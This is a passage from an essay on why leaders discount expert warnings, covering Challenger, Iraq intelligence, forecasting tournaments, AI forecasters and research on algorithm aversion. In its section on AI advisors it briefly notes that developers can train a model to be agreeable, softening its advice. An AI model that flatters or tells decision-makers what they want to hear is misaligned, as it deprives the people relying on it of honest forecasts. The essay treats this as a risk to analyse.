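The commission found that, long before that evening, NASA had played down the joint problem in its briefings even as the problem grew worse, and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint for six flights in a row. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were mostly following their rules, and that each flight that came back with damaged seals made the damage look more normal. On this account, a more civil telephone call would not have saved Challenger, because people had wrongly concluded from years of successful flights that the damage was acceptable.

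### Iraq

The warning about post-war Iraq reached the White House. In January 2003, two months before the invasion, US intelligence agencies completed *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003). Paul Pillar supervised the assessment as the officer for the Near East and South Asia at the National Intelligence Council, which writes on behalf of all the agencies. The analysts expected the process of building a democracy to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They also saw a "significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it, according to a passage Haass quotes in *War of Necessity, War of Choice*. A companion paper warned that the occupation could boost Islamic extremists in the region, and both papers went to the White House, according to History News Network's *Intelligence studies in 2003 foretold situation in Iraq*.

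The people planning the invasion had not asked for the intelligence assessments of Iraq. The formal request came from Haass, then the State Department's director of policy planning. But in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar (2006) wrote that the agencies had taken up the subject on their own initiative, and that no policymaker requested an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Pillar believed that the administration had already decided to invade and wanted intelligence mainly to justify that decision.

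In February 2003, the Army's chief of staff told senators that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defense secretary publicly called the figure wildly off the mark. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that the administration had failed to take into account warnings that Iraq would need a large, long-term American force to contain the violence, according to The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure*. The committee's *Report on prewar intelligence assessments about postwar Iraq* (2007) includes the further charge that the administration kept the sobering assessments from the public.

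The analysts' wording made their warning easier to discount. A "significant chance" could mean 20% or 60%. The warning was also conditional, so an official who assumed that American troops would keep order could agree with it and still send too few.

The administration was much less sceptical of the same agencies when it liked their conclusions. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence* summarises the Senate's 2004 finding that they had overstated the evidence for these claims or had none.

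### Removing the advisor

A leader can also remove the person who brings bad news. In August 1963, Paul Kattenburg, a Vietnam expert at the State Department, told senior officials that their policy was failing. The department took him off Vietnam and gave him a series of minor assignments. His colleagues understood, without being told, that speaking up could hurt their careers too.

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed three senior officials after their organisations produced unwelcome findings. In March President Trump asserted that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States, and he invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged gang members. In April the National Intelligence Council, which had also written the Iraq paper, assessed that the government was probably not directing those operations, though FBI analysts partly disagreed.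 In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, replied that without evidence for the firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. The New York Times published emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. Her defenders said he was asking for missing context. The emails show that a senior official worried about the political effect of the text before the council finished it, but they don't prove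 why Collins lost the job.

On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and called the numbers rigged. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, was more moderate, saying that the revisions were unusually large and the president wanted people who would make the data more reliable. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The commissioner doesn't calculate the figures, and the bureau routinely revises them as late replies from employers come in.

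Large revisions are a fair reason to examine a statistical agency's methods. In September the bureau estimated that it had overcounted jobs in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. But firing the commissioner does not make employers answer the survey sooner. Trump had also been more willing to trust good numbers. After a strong jobs report in March 2017, his press secretary relayed his message that the figures may have been phony in the past but were very real now.

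The replaced official is only part of the cost. The next commissioner may publish perfectly honest figures, and many people will still wonder.

### The warnings that came to nothing

These stories can't support the conclusion that leaders should listen to whoever disagrees with them, because they leave out the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Historians write about ignored warnings that came true, and inquiries are held after disasters. The people on the Challenger teleconference had a similar gap in their evidence when they looked only at flights with damaged seals and left out the flights without damage.

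Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and acting on a warning costs a fifth of the damage it would prevent. They should ignore all 100. About ten disasters will follow, and investigators will find that officials had been warned of each one.

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes were usually made by the leaders who used intelligence, and less often by the people who collected or analysed it. But he did not think leaders could fix the problem by being more receptive, because evidence before a crisis is usually ambiguous and a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which teach people to ignore it. In May 1973, for example, Israel mobilised against an Egyptian attack that never came. The head of military intelligence had thought an attack unlikely,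 and his reputation improved as a result. He again thought an attack unlikely in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

Betts ended by recommending "tolerance for disaster", which is hard advice to give a minister and sounds like an excuse. It would be a poor excuse for the Challenger launch. A 13% risk of losing the shuttle and its crew was more than enough reason to wait for warmer weather, since a delay would have done far less harm. The engineers would have been right even if Challenger had landed safely, as it would have done about seven times in eight, so the outcome alone is a bad test of whether leaders should have listened to an expert.

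In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy looked for ways to recognise a good warning in advance. They studied people who had correctly predicted disasters and found that many were recognised experts who argued from data, while their critics often objected only that nothing similar had happened before. These are sensible things to look for, but Clarke and Eddy started with people who had been right, and people who were wrong may have had the same traits. One of their examples is Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who saw trouble coming before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010, Whitney also predicted hundreds of billions of dollars of defaults by American cities, counties and other local governments, which did not happen.

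In *Warning about War* (2020), Meyer, De Franco and Otto are more careful about hindsight. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade someone, and ask whether that person noticed it, believed it and had reason to prioritize it over other problems. This is a fairer way to judge the leaders, but it doesn't show how often ignored warnings are right.

Even a good warning usually contains some wrong judgments. The Iraq paper, as quoted by Gordon and Trainor, listed the "relative weakness of political Islam in Iraq" among the country's advantages, but religious parties won the elections of 2005. According to Militarist Monitor's *Heads in the Sand*, the Senate committee adopted its report on the Iraq papers by 10 votes to 5, with two Republicans in the majority. Other Republicans objected, with some justification, that the report's conclusions picked out the judgments that looked prescient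 afterwards.

Ford's history is stronger evidence because it follows one group of analysts through many judgments. He concludes that the CIA was more accurate on Vietnam than the rest of the government, though its record at the big decisions was mixed. In October 1964 its estimators expected North Vietnam to respond to gradual bombing by pausing its attacks, and the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disagreed. Experts also rejected warnings from other experts. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, CIA headquarters dismissed a warning from its own station in Saigon because it contradicted what headquarters had already published. Judging how reliable the experts were would require scoring every forecast, including the unremarkable ones. American intelligence agencies later tried to get such scores by running forecasting tournaments.

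### What carries over to an AI advisor

Unlike the estimates board in 1963, an AI advisor has no career reason to soften a forecast. But the officials around it still have careers, and Rostow and Reinartz could have left out a model's conclusion as easily as they left out an analyst's or an engineer's. The AI's lack of career pressure won't help much if the rail ministry's forecast has to pass through three managers who promised a June opening.

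A model is also easier to remove than a commissioner. McEntarfer's dismissal was national news the same day, but a ministry can change its AI advisor's instructions, ask the developer to retrain it or switch to a competitor, and the public may never find out. Developers can also train a model to be agreeable, which would soften its advice without any threats.

Officials can reverse the burden of proof on an AI advisor in exactly the same way, and they can do it faster. Thiokol's managers took half an hour to change their recommendation. In that time, an official could ask a model to reconsider twenty times, with a hint about the preferred answer, and forward the one reply that suits the minister. The ministry should keep every answer and decide beforehand what chance of failure is enough to stop a project.

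An AI advisor has a large advantage over the people in these cases because it can give a probability for each of thousands of questions. Boisjoly had no number to give, and the Iraq analysts wrote "significant chance". An institution that saves the AI's probabilities can count how often the warnings it ignored came true. Warnings it acted on are still harder to score, since the action may have prevented the problem.

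However, somebody has to keep the records. Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald could tell the commission what Thiokol had first recommended. A model won't come forward after an accident, so if the ministry has deleted the logs, investigators may never learn that there was a warning.

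## Why did accurate forecasting tournaments seldom change decisions?

From 2010, the US intelligence agencies collected the probabilities that the Iraq papers had lacked. They paid for a prediction market and a forecasting tournament. Both were often more accurate than ordinary intelligence analysis, but hardly anyone in government used them.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a classified network, and its users traded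 points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities and the organisers score them once they know what happened. They can also combine the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a report from a Washington think tank, traces the idea to a fair in 1906, where Francis Galton collected guesses of the weight of a slaughtered ox. The guesses varied widely, but the median was almost exactly right because people's errors cancelled out. This works only if people make different mistakes. If they have all read the same misleading report, the median will be misleading too.

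### Scoring a probability

Tournaments commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the rail advisor gives each of five lines an 80% chance of opening late, officials give each a 20% chance, and four of the five open late. The advisor scores 0.04 on each of the four late lines and 0.64 on the one that opened on time, and averages 0.16. The officials average 0.52, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

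The score also rewards honesty. If the advisor had rounded its 80% up to 100% to sound decisive, it would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.16. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part disappears only when the forecaster states the true chance. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and skill can't remove it.

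### Accurate and hardly read

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent years collecting predictions from political and economic experts before the agencies held their tournament. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock concluded in a 2005 book that specialists were barely better than dart-throwing chimps. The Good Judgment Project, which he led with Barbara Mellers, then won the agencies' tournament. The project put its forecasters into teams and trained them to resist common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened before. It also used an algorithm to identify the most accurate people, whom it called superforecasters, and gave their forecasts more weight. According to CNAS, the project beat prediction markets, other methods of collecting forecasts and the agencies' own analysts.

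The prediction market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and a later comparison found it more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Such comparisons are somewhat rough, since a phrase like "significant chance" has no number to score. But if the market was even about as accurate as the reports, one would expect analysts to have consulted it often. Samotin and colleagues give a figure of roughly two citations a year, based on one interviewee's estimate that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market during its whole life. Even if the true number were five times higher, agencies that write constantly would have cited it only about ten times a year.

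The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls like the project's into a finished report. The prediction market also lacked a permanent sponsor. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it, then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running an established service was outside the agency's job of developing new methods. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

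Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could count under more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance or doubt about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

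Bureaucratic politics meant mainly that no office was responsible for getting the forecasts used and that analysts gained nothing by citing them. Some analysts may have expected to be worse off if they did. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be apprehensive about a system that recorded "where they were inaccurate". Another pointed out that the prediction market gave everyone's view equal weight, regardless of rank.

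One interviewee explained the lack of interest by arguing that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true of some choices, but the ministry's bus contract was worth signing only if the chance of delay was above 25%. Leaders can't tell whether the difference matters until someone works out the costs. As for accuracy, an analyst who never used the market assumed it was for bored colleagues without "an actual job".

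The low figure for transparency is surprising, because neither a market price nor an average comes with reasons, and it may be too low. One interviewee complained that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, but Samotin and colleagues discuss that complaint as an example of a lack of interest. Most people they asked wanted a crowd forecast in a report to come with an explanation of the method.

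The percentages are only a rough guide to the causes. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to help new forecasting projects survive beyond the research stage. Many people answered with a remedy, such as "find a senior sponsor", and the researchers had to infer the obstacle. The researchers also found interviewees mostly through forecasting projects and academic contacts, and everyone they interviewed knew about the platforms. The sample therefore excluded officials who ignored the market because they had never heard of it, so 48% may be an underestimate of how much ignorance mattered.

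### What leaders wanted to know

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story calls it "self-serving" to explain this by saying that bureaucrats failed to appreciate forecasters' work, as many forecasters would like to believe. Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, often hears from leaders keen to set up their own tournaments, and he nearly always advises them not to.

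Story mainly objects that a tournament needs players, and players want simple questions with indisputable answers. They might forecast whether, by a certain date, North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles, but a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea or what to do about it. The organisers can move their questions closer to what the leader needs, but the answers then become harder to score and the players lose interest. Someone also has to think of each question, so a tournament is poor at warning of a danger nobody has considered.

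The other objections are practical. Running a tournament usually costs at least six figures, and few people enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 employees can run one with its hundred keenest forecasters, but a small firm may struggle to find enough participants.

Story's account fits many of the interviews as well as the original explanation does. One official told Samotin and colleagues that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", which the researchers classed as a lack of interest. But officials may have had no objection to probabilities and judged, correctly, that these particular ones didn't help them. We can't tell from the interviews which it was. Story recommends instead a panel of good forecasters who choose their own sub-questions on a big topic and explain their reasoning. Story is not neutral either, and is now involved with the Swift Centre, which offers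 such panels.

Even Story thinks tournaments are useful where people have strong reasons to lie or where strong emotions lead them astray. A ministry that has publicly promised to open the line in June is a fair example. Whether the line will open by 30 June is also easy to score and important to the ministry's leaders. Story's criticism therefore applies more strongly to tournaments on world politics than to forecasts of an institution's own deadlines.

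### Spraying coca in Colombia

The State Department's Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs did have a scorable question that bore directly on its budget. After Colombia stopped spraying illegal coca crops from the air in May 2015, the bureau had to decide how much to spend on destroying the plants by hand and how much to reserve in case the spraying resumed. CNAS worked with the bureau and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters estimated the chance that Colombia would allow spraying again before President Santos's term ended in August 2018.

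The forecasters thought renewed spraying was unlikely. The bureau already thought so, and the forecast had little effect beyond supporting what it was doing. Richard Glenn, who directed the bureau's programs in the region, said that a high probability of renewed spraying would likely have led the bureau to spend less on manual eradication or shorten those programs.

So a question can suit both forecasters and decision-makers. But Glenn was describing how the bureau would have treated an unwelcome forecast that never came, and promising to follow such a forecast is easier than following it. The bureau also found it hard to decide what probability should trigger a change, because the political damage from a wrong decision had no obvious monetary value. Britain's intelligence agencies have their own crowd forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, and Samotin and colleagues suggest studying it to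 learn how a platform's design affects whether officials use it.

### Unused or unwelcome?

Most of the market's forecasts never reached a decision-maker, so nobody overrode them, and it would be wrong to group them with the warnings about Iraq. The evidence above includes no case in which leaders read a tournament forecast, disliked it and rejected it.

Samotin and colleagues don't report whether analysts avoided unwelcome forecasts by citing the market less often when its forecasts differed from theirs, and 10 to 20 citations would be too few for a reliable comparison. The fear of keeping score does suggest a more general form of rejection. An official can oppose a forecasting system because it will eventually produce something embarrassing, even without knowing what.

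The researchers also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent of interviewees said yes. Such a rule would make it harder to quietly ignore an unwelcome forecast, since the analyst would have to give a reason for rejecting it. One opponent expected the rule to "incentivize checking a box" instead of persuading people that the forecasts were useful.

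### AI forecasters catch up

By 2026 an institution no longer needed a crowd to get a good forecast. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which combines questions about data series, such as share prices or economic statistics, with questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

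The top system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final probability. The institute's test of whether Cassi was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The test therefore didn't show a difference in accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal.

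Harford reports later scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. The best humans and AI systems do much better than guessing, but a minister relying on their forecasts still faces plenty of uncertainty.

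Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems was unfair. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. The AI systems have kept improving since then and answer different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment would still object if the forecasters again worked alone, because the Good Judgment Project's own experiments found that teams did better.

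Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. In an earlier test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. An institution that already follows those markets would gain little from a system that repeats them. Good Judgment also says superforecasters were certain of an interest-rate cut in September 2025, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and an AI system at one point put it below 90%. But when the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores less than 0.01 better than one of 92% on the Brier score, so a single correct call shows very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it says its comparisons with AI in client work are a small sample.

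The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) compete on the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the professionals. A positive score would mean the bots won, and zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
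| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). This strongly supports the claim that the best bots have roughly caught up, and it doesn't depend on forecasts from 2024. The result doesn't extend to every AI system, because it is for a team of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

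The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville now thinks they are close, but has since worked with an AI forecasting company. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. The cup has only about fifty questions, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so luck strongly affects who wins.

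### If we do this, what will happen?

The forecasting successes are on questions such as who will win an election. Leaders more often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy or another, and AI systems have much less of a record on those questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

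Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. The rail ministry might ask how likely the line is to open late if the contractor adds a night shift. Because contractors may add night shifts when a project is in trouble, the correct forecast could be 85% with a night shift and 75% without one, even if the shift helps. The ministry needs a causal estimate of how much adding a night shift would change this line's chance of opening late.

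An AI system could try to estimate the effect of an extra shift by comparing projects that were equally far behind, with and without one. People would find it tedious to make hundreds of such forecasts, but a computer can do it easily. The answer is hard to check, because the ministry will either add the shift or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Good results there would be encouraging, but a system that correctly predicts the effects of decisions in a game could still get them wrong for a railway.

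Forecasters also do worse on some subjects than on others. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An institution planning for AI should not assume that forecasters with a good record on elections will be as accurate about AI.

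### Will institutions use AI forecasts more readily?

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, thought human forecasting failed to change decisions because its methods help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't. Professions, which change slowly, could therefore ignore them. Finnveden guessed that AI would have an easier time, because people already measure AI systems with numbers and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that institutions will have strong reasons to switch.

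AI removes several of the obstacles that Story describes. It doesn't need prizes or entertaining questions. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while anyone can put a question to an AI forecaster immediately. AI can also break a vague worry about North Korea into dozens of precise questions and give reasons for each answer, much as Story's panels do. Published scores should help people learn how accurate the forecasts are.

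The bureaucratic obstacles are harder to remove. Few people other than AI developers are used to measuring AI with numbers, and a ministry won't pick up the habit by buying their software. Someone in the ministry still has to be responsible for the forecasts. An official who feared being compared with a crowd of forecasters has more to fear from an AI that can forecast every project in the department. Alexander is enthusiastic about AI forecasting but still finds it hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously.

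The National Hurricane Center's use of AI models is some evidence for Finnveden's view. But the Center already had routines for scoring forecasts and testing new tools, and its staff learned within days which forecasts were right. The intelligence agencies' prediction market had a good record but lacked those routines and that quick feedback. I expect AI forecasts to spread first in places like the Hurricane Center, and accuracy alone won't be enough to get them adopted elsewhere.

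AI advice can also spread without anyone keeping a record. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. This applies to policy documents in general, and forecasts may be a small part of them. But if officials ask AI systems for forecasts in the same way, their department will never learn how accurate the forecasts were, or which ones officials read but left out.

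Easy forecasts also skip much of the work of forecasting. Harford argues that much of the value lies in that work, because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about what might happen. Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. A minister who has spent an afternoon arguing over why the line might be late has some reason to take the resulting 80% estimate seriously. The minister may find the same estimate easier to dismiss if software supplies it in a minute, though that is a guess, and experiments on how people treat algorithmic advice are better evidence.

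## Do people distrust algorithms, or only algorithms that disagree with them?

In most of these experiments, people don't dismiss a forecast just because it came from a computer. Many give it more weight than the same forecast from a person, at least until they see the computer make a mistake. People are less willing to follow advice that contradicts their own judgment, but this may be just as true of human advice. Few researchers have compared how people respond when a computer disagrees with them and when a person does.

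### How far people move

To measure how much people use advice, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice, then ask for a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the gap that the person closes:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a railway official puts the chance of a late opening at 20%, sees that the AI advisor puts it at 80%, and settles on 38%. The official has moved 18 of the 60 points towards the advisor's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.30. The weight would be 0 if the official had ignored the advice and 1 if the official had adopted it completely.

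The official who stops at 38% is fairly typical. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move 30 to 35% of the way towards somebody else's estimate, although they would generally be more accurate if they went halfway. Going halfway is a good rule for advice from one randomly chosen person, but an advisor with a better record than one's own deserves more weight.

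The measure can hide a backlash against unwelcome advice, because researchers commonly count any score below 0 as 0. An official who reacts to the warning by lowering the estimate from 20% to 15% has moved away from the advice, but gets the same score as one who ignored it. This could matter in a ministry, though it hardly matters when people are guessing a stranger's weight.

### Losing trust after a mistake

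Psychologists had long suspected that people resist advice from a formula. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments, with about 2,400 people, that tested when this happens. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a human whose advice is no better.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real students had done, using eight facts about each one, such as test scores and work experience. Before the forecasts that counted, some people made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some watched a statistical model do the same, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

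Choosing the model's forecasts was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the human forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. The pattern held in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

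Part of the trouble was that people expected far too much. In the airline task, those who had seen no results thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected human forecasters to get 17 right, when people got about 2. But after seeing results, people consistently lost confidence in the model, while their confidence in the human forecasters, who had made bigger mistakes, hardly changed.

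This is awkward for a ministry that scores its advisor, as ministries should. Even a well-calibrated advisor will sometimes warn of a delay that doesn't happen, and officials may remember those cases. Showing officials their own record alongside the advisor's may not help, because in these experiments people who saw both records still turned away from the model. They saw the results case by case, though, and a summary might work better. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, though still less than they should have been.

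### Preferring the machine

Logg and her co-authors studied how people respond to an algorithm's advice before they have seen it make mistakes. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked how much he weighed. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The researchers used the same method with forecasts of songs' chart rankings and of whether one stranger would find another attractive.

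| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the railway example, the difference in the top row would move the official's estimate from 20% to 47% instead of 38%. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

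The two sets of experiments don't really conflict. Most people in the 2015 experiments were also willing to use the model if they hadn't seen it err. When Logg's team repeated the airline task without showing participants any results, 88% of people preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. The gap suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment.

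People can also prefer an algorithm and still give its advice too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people learned that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the best weight was about 0.5, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when the best weight was close to 1.

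National security professionals, the participants most like the readers of an intelligence report, behaved differently. Logg's team compared 70 of them, mostly US government employees and contractors, with 301 people from an online panel. Besides guessing the man's weight, both groups forecast Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. This is weak evidence that experts lose accuracy by ignoring advice, because the result covers only three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. The study provides better evidence that experts ignore advice whether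 it comes from a person or an algorithm.

### A little control

People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test. They told everyone about an available statistical model that missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When using the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

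A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control they needed.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles encouraged them to use it about as much as letting them adjust by ten, even though the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. People who could make changes also forecast more accurately than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. These results don't show whether overrides improve forecasts in real workplaces.

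A ministry could copy this, but it should check how close the forecast is to a threshold that matters. If officials may change each forecast by up to 10 points, they can turn an 80% chance of delay into 70%. The replacement buses would still be worth booking, because that needed only a 25% chance. But the ministry was going to move the public date only if the chance was above 75%, so the adjustment would let the minister keep the announced date. With a limit of two points, the forecast would stay above 75% and the date would still move. The people forecasting the students' scores also had no personal stake in them, whereas a minister who has promised June may not be satisfied with lowering the forecast to 78%.

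### Weaker aversion in newer studies

Recent experiments provide little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments in which 841 people compared algorithms and humans as decision-makers in finance and dating. People cared about how much control they would keep and the likely quality of the outcome, and the weight they gave each depended on the setting. Participants in Antoniou's experiment judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and they did not systematically favour answers from human economists over those from AI chatbots.

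An average near the middle can include people with firm views on both sides. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when made to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many became more favourable to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their preference at all.

Such prior attitudes could affect whose advice people follow when advisors disagree. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, gave 804 people conflicting investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. Those who already liked algorithms were more inclined to follow the algorithm, and those who thought well of human experts were more inclined to follow the expert. The study measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that a minister may already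 lean towards an AI advisor or the ministry's own engineers before reading either report.

### Advice that contradicts people

All the advice in these experiments differs somewhat from people's first estimates, but it isn't unpleasant to learn that a stranger weighs more than you thought. A few studies come closer to the minister's situation.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers who think for themselves can catch the system's mistakes, but a fair system will not correct biased officers who follow only the recommendations they already agree with.

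The public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this kind of behaviour selective adherence. They gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. They told some people that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In one experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

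When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They ran the study shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. They suspect the scandal had made officials more careful, which would mean that selective adherence isn't inevitable.

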